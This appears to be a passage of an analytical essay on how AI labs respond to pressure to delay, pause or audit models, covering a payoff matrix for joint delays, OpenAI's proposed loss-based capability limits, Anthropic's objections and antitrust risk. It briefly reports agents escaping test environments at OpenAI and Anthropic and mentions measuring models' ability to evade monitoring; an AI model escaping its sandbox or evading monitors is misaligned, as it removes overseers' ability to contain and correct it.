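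| Publish test results | Labs agree under moderate pressure | A lab keeps refusing after officials ask | Mostly fits |
| Outside audits | Labs hire auditors but give them no power to block a release | A lab refuses any audit, or gives an auditor a veto | Too early to score |
| Staged access | Labs accept it for dangerous abilities while they can sell most customers another model | A lab puts a model it considers dangerous on open sale without added safeguards | Fits |
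| Conditional promise to pause | Labs promise to pause if rivals do, but avoid promises to pause alone | A lab makes or keeps a promise to pause alone, and acts on it | Mixed |
| Fixed delay | A lab refuses unless the government orders it or rivals join in | A lab alone accepts a date that campaigners set | Fits, on thin evidence |
| Cancellation | A lab cancels only under a legal order or with a replacement close | A lab drops a popular flagship for good after a campaign, with nothing to replace it | Fits |

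This score overstates how accurate the predictions are, because most of the year's events had already happened when the predictions could first be compared with the record. They can only be tested properly against what labs do from now on.

The evidence on publishing comes mainly from disclosures that labs chose to make. In November OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and it did four days later. These figures measure ability, though, so a lab could publish them without disclosing a failed safety test.

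Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline. The important question will be whether a lab has to delay a launch if an auditor finds a serious problem days beforehand.

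The clearest examples of staged access are Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic could limit the danger from them without giving up all its revenue, because it kept selling other models.

The prediction is least accurate for promises to pause. Anthropic behaved as predicted. In February 2026 it dropped its own commitment to pause and replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are published goals that it grades itself against. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that acting alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. But in August OpenAI acted alone on its own commitment to stop some work at a dangerous level of hacking ability. OpenAI gave up little because the pause was short and partial, but under the prediction even a pause like this should be rare.

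No lab is known to have agreed to a fixed delay demanded by campaigners. OpenAI chose the length of its own pauses and kept the power to end them. In their November lawsuit, the nonprofits ask a court to impose a halt, which could force a lab to wait even if nobody there was persuaded. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while the suit was undecided.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the prediction in the table because OpenAI had a replacement on sale within weeks. The cancellation would have disproved a simpler prediction that labs never cancel core products.

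### Why a shared limit costs each lab less

If all the leading labs delay by a month, customers who want a better model can't get one by switching labs. In the main example, this eliminates the 2 percent loss and cuts the cost by about 70 percent, from $1.84 billion to $0.54 billion.

That doesn't mean each lab would keep to an agreement. Suppose two labs of Anthropic's size are about to release similar models, and any customers one loses go to the other. Compared with both releasing on time, the first lab's result over the next year would be:

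| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab delays** | −$0.54 billion | −$1.84 billion |
| **Lab releases** | +$1.3 billion | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the lab is $1.84 billion better off if it releases. An agreement would need a penalty large enough to cancel that gain. If a lab that cheated had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $3.7 billion.

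Even if nobody cheats, a joint delay costs each lab $0.54 billion. A lab would want one only if it expected at least that much benefit, for example from preventing an accident or avoiding stricter laws.

This helps explain why labs have been much more open to joint pauses than to pausing alone. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). But it would stop only if its competitors verifiably stopped too, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Mowshowitz similarly interprets its October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

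The audit deadline is a small example of a shared obligation. All six companies face the same date, so none has to slow its work for an auditor while the others carry on. But the accord is voluntary, and an audit costs much less than delaying a release.

### The proposals of November and December

Pachocki went beyond publishing OpenAI's figures and called for industry-wide limits, Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 23 in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki proposed measuring models by perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and perplexity describes how uncertain it is about the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

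Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A lab would not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards for each step up. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented shared rules as a way to keep cautious labs from falling behind, and that OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

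OpenAI has not published a figure for that cost. It kept ChatGPT and its developer service running throughout the pause, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so it lost no existing sales directly. But it abandoned a training run in which an agent had escaped its test environment, and it would have to start a new run. A rival could use the time to catch up.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures". But he thought a limit based on loss had three weaknesses, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail.

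The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

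Labs could also cheat easily. Kaplan argued that a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. If a limit applied only to pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

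Mowshowitz independently raised the first objection. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from work done after pretraining. He added that scores are hard to compare between labs that divide text into tokens differently or train on different data.

These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan suggested measuring a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would catch more of what makes a model dangerous, but labs would have more to argue about when deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

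Each lab also has a commercial reason to prefer a measure that would stop its rivals first. That is a good reason to have someone other than the labs choose the final measure, though it doesn't make Kaplan's examples wrong.

### Antitrust and enforcement

A limit agreed between competitors could be illegal. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by several companies to withhold better products looks a lot like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

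Companies have also used joint delays to protect themselves. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. An agreement to delay AI models could protect the public, or it could give every lab a break from expensive competition while customers kept paying for older models. Outsiders would have trouble telling which was happening.

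Pachocki's proposal reduces this risk because each lab would adopt the limit individually. A court could still look for an agreement behind several matching decisions. Legislation would be safer for the companies, and competitors are generally free to lobby for it together. The employees who signed July's petition similarly asked the US government to support an international effort.

A law could also impose the penalty that a voluntary limit lacks. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Until someone settles those questions, a lab gives up almost nothing by agreeing with the proposal, so its support is weak evidence of what it would do if a limit stopped a release.

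Another problem is that a lab outside the agreement could win customers from the labs inside it. Governments might encourage a lab to stay out. OpenAI's post describes a growing national stake in having the most capable systems, and a government that believes this may not want its companies to wait.

### Do labs that fear their own products behave differently?

The cases from before 2025 mostly involve companies whose leaders thought their products were good for the world, or at least harmless. Many people who run AI labs think their products could be catastrophic, so they may hold models back for reasons that no comparison with Facebook or Google can capture.

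*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Some signers of the July petition help run these companies, so they can act on their fears without having to persuade a hostile management.

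A belief like this changes the concession cost even if a leader cares only about the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its most recent private funding round, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. At that valuation, a month's delay costing $1.84 billion is worthwhile if it removes a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. Someone who believes the danger is anywhere near 10 percent should find many delays worthwhile.

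The calculation works only if waiting removes the risk. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the same month, the delay spares the lab some blame but leaves the world no safer. Kaplan gave roughly this reasoning for dropping Anthropic's promise. A sincere fear of AI can therefore lead a company to keep going, using an argument that a company worried only about a bad product wouldn't need.

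Anthropic's governance gives its leaders some room to put safety ahead of profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial interest will generally elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force the company's leaders to release a model.

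Investors could still make caution expensive. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites reports from several media outlets that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Morningstar estimates that the higher figure is about 31 times July's annualised revenue. If that ratio held, permanently losing $1.3 billion in annual revenue would reduce the company's value by about $40 billion. Morningstar also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases.

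Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, pointing out that its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats self-improving AI as the core of the business plan. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it may understate what the founders would give up. But it also tells investors what to expect, and they could reasonably feel misled if Anthropic later stopped work unilaterally for a long time.

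OpenAI's August pause is better evidence that fear of the product matters. The company slowed some of its most important training just as investors were complaining that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own models got out of test environments. No campaign was powerful enough to force either decision.

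But Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, 刘 reports. Neither lab gave up a product it was already selling widely. Their leaders' beliefs seem to make labs quicker to act on their own bad test results, but not much more willing to let outsiders decide when a model comes out. A harder test of those beliefs would come if a lab's own staff thought a popular flagship was too dangerous to sell, but the model was ready, no replacement was coming and a rival was about to launch.
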